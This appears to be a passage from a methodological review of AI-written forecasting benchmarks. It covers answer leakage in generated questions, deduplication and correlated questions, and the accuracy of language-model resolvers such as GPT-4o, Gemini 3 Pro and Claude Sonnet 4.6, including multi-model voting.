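Open-ended questions can give away the answer more directly. Chandak and colleagues told their writing model not to reveal the answer, yet over 40% of the questions that passed selection contained its exact words. Llama 4 Maverick rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a simple text search removed the rest.

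A text search can't catch everything. One of their sample questions is about the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, whom parliament was due to confirm by 17 July 2025. The answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, appears nowhere in the question. But the forecasting models saw news only up to a month before each resolution date, and in mid-June a forecaster would first have had to consider whether Ukraine would change its prime minister at all. The question reveals that it would and gives the date of the vote. The remaining forecasting problem is real, but easier than the one a forecaster in June would have faced.

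Leaks are especially harmful in training. Chandak and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on three versions of their data. The model became worse at forecasting when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. It improved when trained on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, and improved more with only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter. This is good evidence that the filters work, although it doesn't measure how many subtle leaks remain.

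Even a question that a person wrote in advance can leak its answer if researchers choose it after it resolves. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher included the question in a 2025 test because it had resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the date of the test can rule out Yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that could have resolved to any of their possible answers by the test date.

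### Keeping the answer out

One safeguard, applied after a model has written its questions, is to add altered copies that resolve the other way, so that Yes is no longer the safe guess. This balances the answers, but the questions are still oddly specific. If the original asks about a particular street, for example, the copy might ask about the next street, which nobody would have asked about either.

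Another check is to find out when the answer first became knowable. Goel and colleagues discarded a question about which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. The body named Mexico in January 2026, but GPT-5.5 searched the web and judged that public evidence had already made the answer clear in November 2025, before the test period began. If so, a model could have answered correctly from existing news without forecasting. Goel and colleagues also removed questions that models could not answer even with full access to later news, because the recorded answers might be wrong. This probably also removed some sound questions whose answers were hard to find.

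A cleaner approach is to keep the outcome from the question writer. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions using only news from before a chosen date. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked up what had happened. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 of these questions and tested it on 293 that people had written for Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model that had learned only the quirks of AI-written questions would probably not improve this much on human-written ones. However, part of the improvement came from more realistic confidence, since the model's calibration error (the gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happened) fell by about half.

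Hiding the outcome from the AI that writes the questions doesn't guarantee a balance of Yes and No answers. Wang and colleagues let some of their agents search the open web when outcomes were already visible, and restricted others to earlier sources. By their counts for each subject, about 62% of questions resolved Yes both in the subjects where agents could search freely and in those where they could not. The two groups cover different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that seeing the outcome was not the main reason for the high share of Yes answers. The choice of events and thresholds may matter more. In an earlier run, 63% of their AI-written questions resolved Yes, against 22% of the questions they took from Polymarket. Pooling the two kinds would let a forecaster gain points just by recognising where each question came from.

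A perfectly worded question can still fail in a backtest if the forecaster finds the answer online. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested about 390 resolved questions with Google searches limited to pages dated before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer, usually because the page had been updated after the question opened. Better question writing can't fix this, so backtests need a separate safeguard, such as a frozen archive.

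Live questions avoid both problems, because the answer doesn't exist yet. Metaculus runs MiniBench, an automated tournament of live questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) releases up to 50 new questions a day, most of them about the next day, such as the price of a particular breed of pig in China. In *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), one agent writes batches of about 50 questions with a 24-hour horizon, aimed at the weaknesses of the forecaster being trained. Such short horizons give quick feedback but leave out most questions about regulation and policy, which can rarely be settled in a day. Those questions formed the largest group in the set by Bosse and colleagues.

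## Detecting duplicate and overlapping questions

A system that writes questions from thousands of news articles will sometimes write the same question twice, because many articles cover the same event. More often, it will write two different questions that depend on one event. Bosse and colleagues' published sample questions include one on whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would fly a second orbital mission between mid-October and the end of 2025, and another on whether it would launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission in the same period. The second flight carried ESCAPADE, so one launch in November 2025 settled both questions.

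### Kinds of overlap

A simple text comparison will find questions listed twice in the same words, but reworded duplicates are harder to find. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, give the example of Kalshi's "Which party will win the Senate?" and Polymarket's "Senate control after the 2024 election?". They define two questions as equivalent, regardless of wording, if they resolve Yes in exactly the same outcomes. If every outcome that resolves one question Yes also resolves the other Yes, the first implies the second. For example, J.D. Vance winning the 2028 presidential election implies a Republican win.

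Questions that differ only in a date or threshold are usually nested in this way. For example, a hurricane season with at least 18 named storms also has at least 15. Small differences in wording can also change the answer. *Semantic Trading* (Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu, 2025) describes "Will X happen by November 30?" and "Will X happen in November?" as near-duplicates, but if both questions open in September and X happens only in October, the answers differ.

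Other questions share a cause. Capponi and colleagues' AI agent linked a question about American tariffs on European alcohol with one about European tariffs on the United States. Neither outcome implies the other, but a forecaster who misjudges the trade dispute will probably get both wrong. Gebele and Matthes call all such pairs "independent", even Donald Trump winning the presidency and the Democrats winning the Senate in 2024. That label is harmless in a search for identical contracts, but it would be badly wrong to use it to judge how much separate evidence two questions provide.

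### Embeddings, clusters and a final check

A set of 1,499 questions contains more than 1.1 million pairs, so Bosse and colleagues used a method that takes little compute to find likely duplicates and a language model to judge them.

1. An OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, turned each question's title and description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
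2. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, grouped questions with a similarity of at least 0.85. Groups can grow by chaining, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three may end up together.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, looked for true duplicates within each group. Its prompt contained two questions with their resolution criteria and asked whether they were "asking the same thing in different ways".

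A pair below the 0.85 threshold never reaches the language model. The duplicates most likely to be missed this way are rewordings with very different background sections, which can easily happen when two agents start from different articles. DBSCAN also has a setting for how many neighbours a question needs to start a group. The default in the scikit-learn library is five, counting the question itself. At that setting, the algorithm would treat an isolated pair of duplicates as noise, and the pair would go unchecked. Bosse and colleagues do not report the value they used.

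The language model is more likely to struggle with dates and numbers. Changing "15 named storms" to "18" usually alters an embedding very little, so such pairs reach the model, but the prompt has no rule on whether they count as duplicates. Depending on how strictly it judges them, the model would either leave duplicates in or throw out good questions. Bosse and colleagues don't report how many questions this step removed, or whether anyone checked the removals.

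### A check of 180 pairs

To test their deduplication, Bosse and colleagues sorted the remaining questions into 12 topics with a different clustering algorithm and had GPT-5.2 rate 15 random pairs from each topic, from 1 (completely different) to 4 (duplicates). It rated none of the 180 pairs as duplicates, and they say this validates the deduplication.

The test was too weak to show that. The 12 topics contain about 134,700 pairs, and few pairs drawn at random would be duplicates even if duplicates were common. A question in the largest topic can be paired with 336 others, of which perhaps one is its duplicate. If one question in ten had a duplicate in its own topic, the set would contain about 75 duplicate pairs, and a check like this would still find none of them 78% of the time. Even if every question had a duplicate, the check would find none about one time in twelve. It also could not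 find duplicates that the clustering had put in different topics.

The four pairs that GPT-5.2 rated 3 are more informative. A rating of 3 means that the two questions concern the same events and differ only in details such as dates or thresholds. Two pairs were about the COP30 climate talks, one about Iran's nuclear programme and one about extreme weather. Scaling up each topic's result suggests that the full set contains roughly 400 such pairs, but an estimate based on four pairs could easily be several times too high or too low.

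A better check would compare each question with its nearest neighbour by embedding, where duplicates are most likely to be. That takes at most 1,499 comparisons. It would still miss rewordings with dissimilar embeddings, so researchers should also plant known duplicates. For example, a person could reword 100 of the questions and add the copies before deduplication. The share of these copies that the system catches is its recall. Planting another 100 copies with a changed date or threshold would show how often the system removes questions it should keep.

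### Matching contracts across markets

Traders have a financial reason to look for matching contracts across platforms, because when the prices differ, buying Yes on one platform and No on the other can guarantee a profit. Several research groups have therefore used language models to look for matches. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* searched for logical links within Polymarket. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) addresses the related task of matching news sentences to the markets they cite.

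| Study | The model's task | Correct among the model's matches | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebele and Matthes | Find equivalent or nested contracts among 102,275 events on ten platforms | Possibly above 98% | 99.9% for the retrieval step |
| *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* | Find logically dependent pairs among 305 election markets | 13 of 374 (3.5%) | Not measured |
| Capponi and colleagues | Label pairs of markets as having the same or opposite outcomes | 51% to 73%, depending on the month | Not measured |
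| *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* | Match news sentences to markets | 97.6% | Tested separately on a small set |

Much of the gap between 3.5% and 98% comes from what each study counted as correct. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model, to check all 46,360 pairs of markets due to end on the day of the 2024 US election. The model flagged 1,576 pairs as dependent. Of these, 374 passed an automated logic check, and the researchers confirmed 13 of the 374 (3.5%) by hand. They counted only pairs that could guarantee a profit, so matching the winner of a swing state with the winner of the presidency was an error, although the two are plainly related. The model also made real mistakes, such as confusing the popular vote with the electoral college or the Senate with the House. Eight ambiguous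 markets appeared in 1,469 of the invalid pairs.

About 10% of the model's outputs were unusable, and the paper reports no check of the 40,057 pairs that the model labeled independent. The paper's breakdown by market type also contains an error, because it lists 11 confirmed pairs of one type but reports that only four pairs of that type had passed the logic check.

Gebele and Matthes had more success with a different search method. For each contract, they searched other platforms for contracts in the same subject category with overlapping dates, and retrieved the 20 most similar. Unlike a fixed threshold, this can find a match whose wording is only moderately similar, as long as few other contracts are closer. Language models then compared the contracts' rules in two passes. On 1,000 of the harder pairs, the system's labels agreed closely with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.94, where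 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The 99.9% recall figure means that nearly all the verified matches were among the 20 nearest neighbours. But the system seems to have verified only pairs it had already retrieved, so a match too distant to retrieve would not have counted as a miss. The paper also reports a false-positive rate below 2% without defining it. If this is the share of reported matches that were wrong, precision was above 98%. If it is the share of unrelated pairs the system accepted, precision could be far lower, because accepting even 1% of some two million candidates would produce about 20,000 false matches, more than the 13,130 relations the system found.

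Most of the known errors were missed matches, often because a contract had very specific rules or left its scope unstated. The one reported false match involved contracts on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport, and their readings often differ. Both the human annotator and the AI system got this pair wrong. The prompt may have contributed to the AI system's error, since it told the model to ignore "alternate but standard data sources", which makes sense for contracts that name different news agencies but not for ones that use weather stations in different places.

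Gebele and Matthes caught this error by comparing the rules and, where possible, the outcomes of contracts that the system had matched. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Two Models of Event Finality* that matching outcomes are weak evidence that two contracts are equivalent. Contracts with different time zones, thresholds or postponement rules can still resolve the same way if the difference doesn't affect the result. In 2024, Polymarket's presidential contract depended on media networks calling the race, and Kalshi's depended on who was inaugurated. Both resolved for Trump, but a disputed election could have made them resolve differently. Nechepurenko's strictest standard for a match requires the same payout in every possible case, though the paper doesn't report any pairs that meet it.

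Capponi and colleagues also judged their agent by how the markets resolved. They ran it 30 times on Polymarket questions from each of four months in 2025. Its average accuracy was between 60% and 73% in April, May and June, but only 51% in July. They describe most of these results as well above chance, but chance here is higher than 50%. If 30% of markets resolve Yes, two unrelated markets will resolve the same way 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), so a program that labelled every pair "same" would score close to the agent's 62% in April and 61% in May.

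In one example from Capponi and colleagues, the agent made a logical error. It was 95% confident that a question on whether Trump would increase tariffs on Canada before May and one on whether he would remove them before May would have opposite outcomes. They can't both resolve Yes, but both could easily resolve No if he leaves the tariffs alone. Capponi and colleagues call the pair "near-textbook", so they missed the error too.

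No published study appears to have compared language models with human moderators at finding duplicates, and platforms do not appear to publish how many duplicates their moderators miss. In the matching studies, people only provided the labels used to score the model. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* used two annotators, neither of whom saw Claude Sonnet 5's labels. The model's precision was 97.6% according to one annotator and 96.2% according to the other, so the result depended little on which annotator judged it.

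### How many independent questions a benchmark contains

Removing every duplicate would still leave questions with related outcomes. Suppose a benchmark has n questions, each forecast score has variance σ², and every pair of scores has correlation r. The variance of the average score is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, compared with σ²/n if the scores were independent. The benchmark is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent questions, called the effective sample size:

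effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Bosse and colleagues' set includes 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza. At an average correlation of 0.1, they carry as much information as 121/13, or about nine, independent questions. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed ten at that correlation. At an average correlation of 0.01, the 121 questions would carry as much information as 55 independent ones.

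The correlation is unknown and surely varies by topic. An American drug approval has little to do with the International Monetary Fund's review of a loan to Pakistan, although both are in the regulatory group. But even small correlations can greatly reduce the effective number of questions in a large set. If the average correlation were 0.01 within each topic and zero between topics, the 1,499 questions would provide as much information as about 540 independent ones. If the average within each topic were 0.1, they would provide as much as about 80, far fewer than the roughly 340 needed to distinguish the 70% and 60% forecasters described earlier.

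The correlation between questions' outcomes is only a rough guide to the correlation between a forecaster's scores on them. For example, "Will the ceasefire hold?" and "Will fighting resume?" have opposite outcomes, so the pair would lower the average outcome correlation. But a forecaster who is too optimistic about the ceasefire will score badly on both. When researchers compare two forecasters, the relevant r is the correlation between the difference in their scores on one question and the difference on another.

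Bosse and colleagues told their question-writing agents to make questions "maximally independent". But each agent worked from a single article or company report, so it could avoid overlap only among its own few questions, not with the thousands that other agents were writing. Prediction markets can have this problem on a much larger scale. Nechepurenko counted 7.6 million "multivariate" contracts, which combine several events, alongside about 153,000 ordinary markets on Kalshi, and warned against treating contracts that share a parent event as independent observations.

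Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions, as it did with some bot-only questions in its early 2026 tournament, to offset possible correlations between their outcomes. Without the weights, the same ten bots would have finished on top, and only the eighth and tenth would have swapped places. Weighting stops one news story from dominating a leaderboard, but related questions still provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the uncertainty in the scores also has to reflect the overlap. One way is to estimate confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related questions instead of individual ones.

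## Tests of AI resolvers on questions with known answers

A forecaster's score also depends on whether the resolver gets the answer right. Three tests of language models as resolvers measured accuracies of 89%, about 95% and 97%, but the tests used very different questions and counted mistakes differently.

### GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket markets

Chainlink Labs sells oracle services, which supply blockchain programs with data from the outside world. An ordinary oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website but not that the report is correct (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). An AI resolver also has to judge what its sources show.

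Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) describe Chainlink's test of such a resolver in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*. They ran 1,660 Polymarket markets, each with more than $100,000 in trading, through three steps.

1. The system rewrote the market's question with explicit dates, keeping the conditions for resolution.
2. It searched the web through a service such as Perplexity or Google's Gemini, then downloaded the full text of the cited pages instead of relying on excerpts.
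3. It reasoned over that text and gave an answer, which counted as correct only if it exactly matched Polymarket's recorded outcome.

Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the system matched Polymarket on 89.3% of the markets, with about 178 mismatches. It matched on 99.7% of sports markets, 85.0% of cryptocurrency markets and 84.3% of political markets. A finished football game has an official score that many outlets repeat, whereas the cryptocurrency and political markets more often involved complicated price thresholds or events with no clear end.

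The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. If those three categories made up the whole set, about 30% of the markets were about sports. The same system would have scored about 97% if 80% of them had been about sports.

Polymarket's own mistakes probably explain few of the 178 mismatches. Even if 1% of its recorded outcomes were wrong, they would account for at most 17. A more serious problem is that Vass and colleagues do not give the markets' dates, the share that resolved Yes, or the version of GPT-4o. They also say that rewriting the questions significantly improved the system's handling of dates, but publish no figures for the system without that step. Chainlink had a commercial interest in a good result, and nobody appears to have repeated the test independently.

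### Gemini 3 Pro against a human expert

Bosse and colleagues resolved their 1,499 AI-written questions in January 2026, two to three weeks after the last deadline. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt, researched each question on the live web. If they did not all agree, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. Both models ran on their "low" reasoning setting, so the results may understate what they could do.

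The prompt required the agents to read the resolution criteria extremely literally and to look hard for the source of record. They had to list every link and search they used and write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question. They also had to imagine that their reasoning contained one subtle mistake and say where it might be. These instructions make a ruling easier for a person to check, but they may not make it more accurate.

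The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. When two of the three agreed, Opus 4.5 sided with them 74% of the time.

An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and disagreed with the AI system on four. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%), using the same method as for annulments.

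In half of these errors, the system failed to notice that a question had no fair answer. It got 95 of the 97 questions that the expert thought could be settled right, or about 98%, but caught only one of the three that needed to be annulled. Three cases are too few to estimate how often it misses such questions, but they suggest that determining outcomes was not its main weakness.

The expert in this check also used AI assistance, so the study would have counted any mistake that those tools shared with the resolver as a success. Bosse and colleagues do not report whether the Gemini agents had disagreed on the questions where the four errors occurred, so it is unclear whether disagreement would have been a useful warning sign.

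### A newer model that could decline to answer

The most recent test, in *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model. The paper examines whether language models can ask informative questions. Eight models each wrote one question for each of 293 Polymarket markets, about an earlier event that might shift the market's price. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned, one model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect by mid-November 2025.

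Sonnet 4.6 tried to resolve all 2,344 of these questions using up to ten searches of the news service AskNews. Its instructions were far more cautious than those Bosse and colleagues gave their agents. It was not allowed to guess or infer, and it had to declare a question unresolvable if any doubt remained. It ruled on 2,152 and declined the other 192 (8.2%).

People then checked Sonnet 4.6's answers to about 160 questions, roughly 20 written by each model, and found that 96.9% of its Yes/No answers were correct. With about five errors in the sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%. Sonnet 4.6 also had to give the date each question was settled, and it got both the answer and the date right 92.6% of the time.

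These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. The people checking the answers searched for evidence themselves, but they also reviewed the model's reasoning, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer can be persuasive. The model could also decline the questions it found hardest. If it had ruled on all 2,344 and got half of the declined ones right, its accuracy would have been about 93%. A resolver that declines hard questions may still be more useful than one that guesses, but its accuracy should be reported with the share of questions it answered.

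No published test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Correcting for the base rate

Most of these questions resolved No, which makes a high accuracy easier to reach. By the AI system's own rulings, always answering No would have been right on 70.6% of the set from Bosse and colleagues. A fairer measure than accuracy is how much of the gap between that baseline and perfection the resolver closed:

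(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.951 − 0.706) / (1 − 0.706) = 0.83

The resolver made about 83% fewer errors than a program that does no research. Because the sample was small, the true reduction could plausibly be as low as 67% or as high as 95%.

The correction matters because resolvers often fail by answering No when they find nothing. With this mix of questions, a resolver that got every No right but missed one Yes in six would still be about 95% accurate. A study should therefore report accuracy separately for questions whose true answer is Yes and those whose true answer is No. The expert found one wrong Yes and one wrong No, too few errors to say whether the system was biased towards No.

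About 70% of Sonnet 4.6's rulings were also No, so with 96.9% accuracy it achieved about 90% of the possible improvement over always answering No. The system of Bosse and colleagues achieved 83%, but that figure counts missed annulments as errors. On the 97 questions that the expert thought could be settled, it achieved about 93%. These small samples provide no real evidence that either resolver was better.

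The Chainlink result can't be corrected in the same way, because Vass and colleagues don't say how many of their markets resolved Yes. The share may well have been low, since Polymarket usually splits an election with ten candidates into ten Yes/No markets, nine of which resolve No. Among the Polymarket markets that Dai and colleagues selected, which excluded sports and cryptocurrency, about 28% resolved Yes. If the same was true of Chainlink's political markets, always answering No would have been right 72% of the time, and GPT-4o's 84.3% would be only about 44% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. The actual share of Yes markets could be quite different, but 84.3% may be much less impressive than it sounds.

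### Finding nothing and answering No

The Gemini agents that Bosse and colleagues used got the question on Venezuela-related sanctions wrong because they found no search results saying that OFAC had added five qualifying names. Few journalists would summarise OFAC's records in the terms of the question, so such results were unlikely even if OFAC had added the names.

An empty search is stronger evidence that an event didn't happen if the search would probably have found the event. Suppose that 30 of 100 questions should resolve Yes, and that a search finds reports of only half of those events. The search will come back empty for 85 questions, 15 of which should resolve Yes, so a resolver that answers No to all 85 will be wrong on 18% of them. If the search finds 99% of the events instead, answering No after an empty search will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Answering No is therefore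 reasonable when an empty search concerns an attack on Greenland, but reckless when it concerns an obscure tender, as in one of Bosse and colleagues' hard cases, which asked whether the EU or Italy would finance, or invite bids for, the East African extension of an undersea cable called Blue-Raman.

An empty search can also mean that the search itself failed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that AI agents in businesses label each piece of evidence they need as found, not found, out of date, or impossible to look up because of an error, and that they never treat a failed lookup as a No. An agent's rules must state in advance whether "not found" counts as a No, which depends on how complete the source is. For the sanctions question, finding too few qualifying names in a complete copy of OFAC's list would justify a No, but finding none through Google would not.

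Telling a model to be careful doesn't remove the problem. Sonnet 4.6 had instructions not to infer, but also to answer No if the condition was never met before the deadline. About 64% of the questions in that test resolved No because nothing had happened in time. The model could rarely have found an article reporting this, so it must often have relied on an absence of reports.

### Sources that an agent can't read, or doesn't

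Sometimes the answer is public but hard for an AI agent to reach. Bosse and colleagues found that nearly all the AI tools they tried struggled with websites that require filling in a form or clicking to load data. The exception was OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The tools also had trouble extracting particular figures from long PDFs.

These problems caused fewer errors than one might expect, because most important data appear in several places. But when the agents rely on a second-hand account, they occasionally misread it.

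Gemini 3 Pro made the more basic mistake of accepting short excerpts from Google's search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Bosse and colleagues had told the agents not to rely on snippets alone, and they say Gemini 3 Pro followed instructions poorly.

Gemini 3 Pro could also misuse a source it had opened. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 grants for a road safety programme on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini checked the current website, found a "last updated" date within that period, and resolved the question. That date shows when the page was last changed, but not what it listed before or after the change. Opus 4.5 did better. Depending on the prompt, it either concluded that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an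 archive of old web pages.

Searching an archive doesn't help if nobody saved the data. Dai and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a business called Phantom would take in more than $200,000 on a particular day. Live dashboards show such figures, but news sources don't keep the daily values, so Sonnet 4.6 could not settle the question later. Dai and colleagues examined 50 of the questions that the model had declined and attributed half to missing or inaccessible data. This is partly because the test let the model search only news.

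### Counting events and putting them in order

GPT-4o did poorly on questions such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, or whether an interest rate rise came before or after a GDP report. Vass and colleagues attribute this partly to language models handling time poorly and losing track of when a page was written relative to the event it describes. They also attribute it to the web rarely containing the answer in usable form, because few journalists count a celebrity's tweets or record the exact order of two announcements.

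The second explanation is likely to matter for longer, because a better model still can't count tweets that it can't find. A count also requires a complete list, since one missed tweet can change the answer and an article about one tweet doesn't show how many others there were. The questions that Sonnet 4.6 declined fit this explanation. Of the 50 that Dai and colleagues examined, 32% involved an event whose absence nobody records or a list that someone would have to check in full. One was whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *Time* within a given period. A resolver can answer Yes after finding two such covers but has to check every cover from the period before answering No.

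Another 18% of the declined questions had a timing problem, such as official data that came out after the deadline. Dates also cause trouble for systems that do answer. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, had experts check when 500 pieces of news first became public. The dates from automated news retrieval were right for only 305 of them. Two fact-checking AI agents raised this to 405, leaving nearly a fifth of the dates wrong. Most such errors would not change a Yes or No answer, but they would when the event happened close to the deadline.

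### Reluctance to annul

Bosse and colleagues' system annulled five of its 1,499 questions, or 0.3%. If the expert's sample is representative, about 58 should have been annulled. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5, and the Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any.

Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to rely on search snippets. This is plausible, because a model that finds an apparent answer may not check the question for flaws. But the prompt probably contributed too. The version they published offers only two rulings, "True" and "False". It mentions annulment twice, first as an outcome that a losing bettor might argue for, and then as a doubt for the agent to list among the weaknesses of its ruling. An agent that followed these instructions would choose one of the two rulings and list its doubts underneath.

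Sonnet 4.6, which had explicit permission not to answer, declined 8.2% of its questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, since the models differed and Bosse and colleagues had already filtered out questions that looked hard to resolve. Declining a question also differs from annulling it. The answer to a question about daily revenue may be on a website that the resolver can't read, in which case it should pass the question to someone who can, rather than annul it. A resolver needs both options, because if it can only answer or annul, it will annul sound questions whenever its search fails.

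### Comparing the three results

The three results range from 89% in 2025 to 97% in 2026. Newer models are probably better resolvers, but these tests can't measure how much better.

| Test | Resolver | Questions | Answer key | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vass and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,660 high-volume Polymarket markets | Polymarket's recorded outcomes | 89.3% |
| Bosse and colleagues | Three Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Opus 4.5 as tiebreaker | 1,499 AI-written questions, heavily filtered | One expert using AI assistance, on 100 questions | About 95% |
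| Dai and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,344 AI-written questions, of which it declined 192 | People who also reviewed its reasoning, on about 160 questions | 96.9% |

The filtering alone could account for much of the difference. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that an AI agent thought another agent could resolve, while Polymarket's traders choose what to bet on without considering whether a language model can check the outcome. None of these tests focused on disputed questions, which Wen and colleagues studied separately.

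Another difference is that some of the outcomes may have been in GPT-4o's training data, since Vass and colleagues do not date their markets. A resolver, unlike a forecaster, can legitimately use a memorised outcome, but it won't have one for a live market, where the event has only just happened. A web search could also have found Polymarket's own page showing the final result, and Vass and colleagues do not mention blocking it. Memorisation is much less of a concern for Bosse and colleagues' questions, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro before many of them had closed.

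In all three tests, the resolver also had an advantage it would lack on a live market, because it ruled after newspapers had corrected early mistakes and agencies had published late data. Questions on a prediction market often have to be resolved within hours, so accuracy in live use could be lower even on the same questions.

Others have nevertheless cited the figures without these qualifications. Allen and colleagues compare Chainlink's 89.3% with UMA's 98.2% for human proposers, although the 98.2% is only the share of proposals that nobody disputed. Kota cites Chainlink's results by category to argue for combining several models.

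Other researchers have used AI resolvers without publishing an error rate. Turtel and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash resolve the 5,620 AI-written questions on which they trained and tested their forecaster. They discarded any question that it could not resolve with high confidence, but they don't report that a person checked the rest. This filter would not have caught the sanctions error if the model had confidently answered No because it found nothing.

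## Combining several AI resolvers and referring hard cases to people

When a single model is confidently wrong, its answer gives no sign of the error. One safeguard is to have several models resolve each question and to escalate it, meaning send it to a person, when the models disagree or seem unsure. Kota tested this on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, and also tested whether the models did better after debating one another.

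### Three models reading the same evidence

The questions came from KalshiBench, a public set of resolved Kalshi markets. Kota kept those that closed in May 2025 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have memorised the outcomes, and used Kalshi's rulings as the answer key. About 41% of the questions resolved Yes, so always answering No would have been right about 59% of the time.

For each question, the search engine Exa retrieved up to ten sources published no later than the day after the market resolved. Every model received the same sources and had to return Yes or No, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasoning. The models could not search again or decline to answer.

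The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and one from OpenAI. Kota identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5 Nano in the text but as GPT-4o in the results tables, so it is unclear which model produced the reported numbers.

In one arm of the experiment, the models answered independently and then voted, either by simple majority or with votes weighted by confidence. In the other, each model answered, read the other two models' anonymised answers and reasoning, and could revise its answer before the vote.

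| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.2% |
| Independent answers, majority vote | 82.9% |
| Independent answers, confidence-weighted vote | 83.4% |
| Vote after a round of debate | 76.1% |

Voting among three models raised accuracy by at most one percentage point over DeepSeek-V3 alone, with the best voting method getting 12 more of the 1,189 questions right. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the published tests compare the voting methods only with each other and with debate. The questions also come from 703 markets, so they are not all independent.

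### Why voting helped so little

If three resolvers are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right whenever all three or exactly two of them are right. For p = 0.82, that gives:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.551 + 0.363 = 0.914

Voting should therefore have raised accuracy from 82% to about 91%, but accuracy rose only to 83% because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. Kota measured correlations of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69 for the three pairs of models. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have been wrong 19% of the time.

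All three models were wrong on the same 114 questions, more than half of the majority vote's 203 errors. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on about seven questions. Even a perfect method of choosing among the three answers would have reached only 90.4%, because it could not correct the questions that all three got wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) describes the same limit for any method that picks among models' answers. In several tests with open-ended answers, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models implied.

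*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures the loss from correlated errors by how many independent votes a panel is worth, using the formula for a benchmark's effective sample size. The formula gives about 1.4 votes for Kota's three models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.60.

Adding models doesn't help much. Kohli's nine models came from seven families but were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the answers are firmer. A vote among 15 models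 was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that errors overlapped more among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A panel of newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than Kota's, but its members might share a larger proportion of them.

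### Missing evidence and shared misreadings

Kota's models could also fail together because they all read the same ten sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but the sources listed confirmed hosts without mentioning him, and all three models answered No.

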